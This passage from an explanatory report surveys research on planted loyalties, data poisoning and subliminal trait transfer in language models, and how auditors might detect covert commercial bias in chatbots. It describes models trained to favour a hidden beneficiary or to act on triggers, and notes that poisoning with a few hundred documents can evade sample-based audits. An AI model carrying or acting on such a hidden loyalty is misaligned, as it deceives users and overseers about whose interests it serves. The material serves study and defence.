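### Reading the training conversations

Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on mixtures of planted conversations and ordinary ones from the WildChat collection. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. They gave this monitor no information about the politician or the loyalty.

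| Planted share of the data | Loyalty activated | Detections by questioning, politician known | Top-rated conversations that were planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 of 150 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 of 150 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 150 | 1 of 3 |

The data audit found a planted conversation in every mixture, while questioning the models found almost nothing. The audit's precision fell from 71 to 33 percent as the share of planted conversations fell, mostly because there were fewer to find. At the highest share, planted conversations were about 6 times as common among the top-rated conversations as in the whole mixture, and at the lowest share they were about 11 times as common. These ratios are rough because only 15 conversations got the top rating.

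Even in the mixture with the smallest share of planted data, a human reviewer would have needed to read only three conversations. Two were ordinary chats with explicit content, and the third gave a user guidance on political violence. The researchers describe their planted data as blatant and see no innocent reason for a training set to contain such an example.

A firm's old sales conversations would look innocent individually, so a monitor that rates them one at a time would have no reason to flag them. The auditor has to count recommendations across all the conversations instead. If the firm's staff recommended its own fund in 7,000 of 10,000 conversations, and an independent adviser would have chosen it in 5,000, the excess of 2,000 is far too large to be chance. Like other measures of steering, this comparison depends on knowing what a disinterested adviser would recommend.

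### A few hundred documents among millions

Planted data made up more than 3 percent of even the most diluted mixture. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that much smaller shares can change a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included documents that trained the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred such documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

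Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to corrupt. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the other documents were about as long as the planted ones, an auditor would have to sample around 1.9 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one planted document.

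Having a language model read every document would remove the sampling problem but could produce far more false alarms than real detections. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents of that length. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 would raise about 155,000 false alarms, against at most 250 real ones. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also warn that sampling and manual inspection become harder as datasets grow.

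The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller training stage that a deployer is more likely to control. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many planted ones were needed. A deployer therefore can't dismiss a few hundred biased conversations just because they are a small part of its data.

But Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviors that follow a fixed trigger. They did not test whether behaviors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages, and further clean training gradually weakened one of the behaviors they studied. More complicated behavior seems to take more examples. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to teach a model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, but the loyalty took their full file of about 60,000 conversations. Steering that depends on a customer's circumstances is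 more like the loyalty than the fixed answer, so it would probably leave more evidence in the data.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

In some cases, someone checking the training data may find nothing. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model only on those numbers, and it developed the same preference.

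Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for a student trained on ordinary numbers. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

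The effect depends heavily on the setup and appears most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in the model Ministral 8B, and a weaker effect when teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that some preferences, such as those for raccoons and giraffes, don't transfer, and that adjusting the model's internal activity didn't induce them either.

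Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. They found none in Llama 3.1. In models that did show it, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and needs less computation. The effect also weakened when they changed the model's standing instructions. One student named wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50 percent of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13 percent without them.

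Later experiments make the effect harder to dismiss. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the habit of answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. The training data contained neither names nor French, so the student had learned both the behavior and the condition that triggers it from the numbers. The students in these experiments also trained through add-ons, so the results don't contradict those of Nief and colleagues. The transfer was partial and varied with the method. Dubiński and colleagues chose such behaviors partly because secret loyalties are hard to study directly.

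A bank could easily meet the conditions for this effect by training a new chatbot on its old chatbot's answers, using an add-on to the same base model and the same standing instructions. If the old chatbot favoured the bank's funds, the new one might learn that preference even if the bank deleted every answer that mentioned a fund. None of these experiments tested a commercial preference, so they give the bank a reason to test the new chatbot but don't show that it is biased.

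### Finding what a reader would miss

Auditors can examine a dataset without relying on what its text appears to say. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the standing instruction *s* that best explains a dataset, by minimising the average of

−log P(answer | question, *s*)

over all its question-and-answer pairs. If a teacher wrote the answers while following some instruction, then in theory no other instruction fits them as well. The search is difficult, so the method settles for an approximate answer. On datasets of numbers from animal-loving teachers, it named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It sometimes succeeded even when a student trained on the same data had not picked up the preference.

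Another of their tests is closer to a deployer's case. They used real examples that a model had selected for agreeing with a hidden instruction, rather than new data written by a teacher, and the method reliably recovered the instruction. A firm that trains its chatbot on the sales conversations that ended well for the firm is also selecting real data, but it selects by sales results rather than a written instruction, so the method might not work as well.

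Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights. They have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, train a copy of the same base model on each, and record how the weights change. A trait that comes from the teacher should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills for each task should change them in different ways. They estimate the direction of the trait as

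*u* = S⁻¹ · Δ

where Δ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Applying S⁻¹ plays down the directions on which the datasets disagree. The auditor then exaggerates the estimated direction in the model and watches what happens to its answers. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without telling the method what to look for.

The method assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks. If every dataset consisted of sales advice, a preference for the firm's funds would be part of the task, and the method could fail to separate the two. An auditor would also need the old chatbot to write about other things, such as recipes or computer code. Because the method returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, it doesn't certify that a model is clean, and Egan and colleagues describe it as a way to screen models.

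### When the suspect is the deployer

An auditor who already suspects a particular beneficiary needs far fewer test conversations. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that a search for planted loyalties in an advanced model would have about 25 high-priority beneficiaries to consider. Including every insider with access to the training systems would add 500 to 2,000 lower-priority people. If an auditor tries 40 possible activation conditions for each beneficiary, with 20 conversations per combination, each beneficiary requires 800 conversations. Testing a single deployer therefore takes 800 conversations, testing 25 beneficiaries takes 20,000, and testing 2,000 takes 1.6 million. Each name added for comparison requires another 800.

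Auditors can also use a bank's accounts to guess when its chatbot might favour it. If they know what the bank earns on each product, they can work out which customers it would profit from misdirecting, and start with them. That puts them close to the highest level of knowledge in the loyalty study. But the chatbot might favour someone other than the bank, such as the company that built the underlying model or a partner that pays the bank for referrals.

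An accidental commercial bias differs from a planted loyalty in ways that affect the audit. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody intended, with a corporation as a possible beneficiary. Its example from a deployed product doesn't clearly fit that definition. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. Whatever the cause, an auditor could have found the behavior by comparing how the model treated Musk and other public figures.

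Asking a chatbot whom it favors is less promising when the bias is accidental. A chatbot that copied its bias from sales staff may have learned nothing about whom the bias serves, so it couldn't name the beneficiary. The low detection rates in the loyalty study are therefore weak evidence of how often an auditor would find such a bias by comparing recommendations. Banerjee and Aarne consider a broad political bias relatively easy to detect in standard tests because it doesn't depend on a trigger. That probably holds for a large commercial bias too, but not for a slight one.

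Accidental tilts may also be less precise. Lamerton and Roger trained a fourth model less selectively, and its loyalty spread to politicians who resembled the intended one. The model supported extreme action in 9 of 17 conversations about one of these politicians and in none of 11 about a less similar figure. A chatbot trained on sales conversations might similarly learn to favour expensive funds in general, including rivals' funds. Swapping the bank's name for a rival's would then show little difference, even though the bank profits from the tilt, so the auditor should also compare expensive funds with cheap ones.

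*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that catching a planted loyalty can stop the same attacker from trying again. An accidental tilt has no attacker to catch, and it is likely to return if a firm retrains its chatbot on the same sales conversations, so the firm has to correct the data.

If a deployer planted the tilt on purpose, the loyalty study applies more directly, but a data audit becomes less reliable because the deployer could leave the incriminating conversations out of the files it gives the auditor. An auditor with enough computing power could retrain the model on those files and compare the two models' recommendations. If only the deployer's version favours the deployer, the files are probably incomplete.
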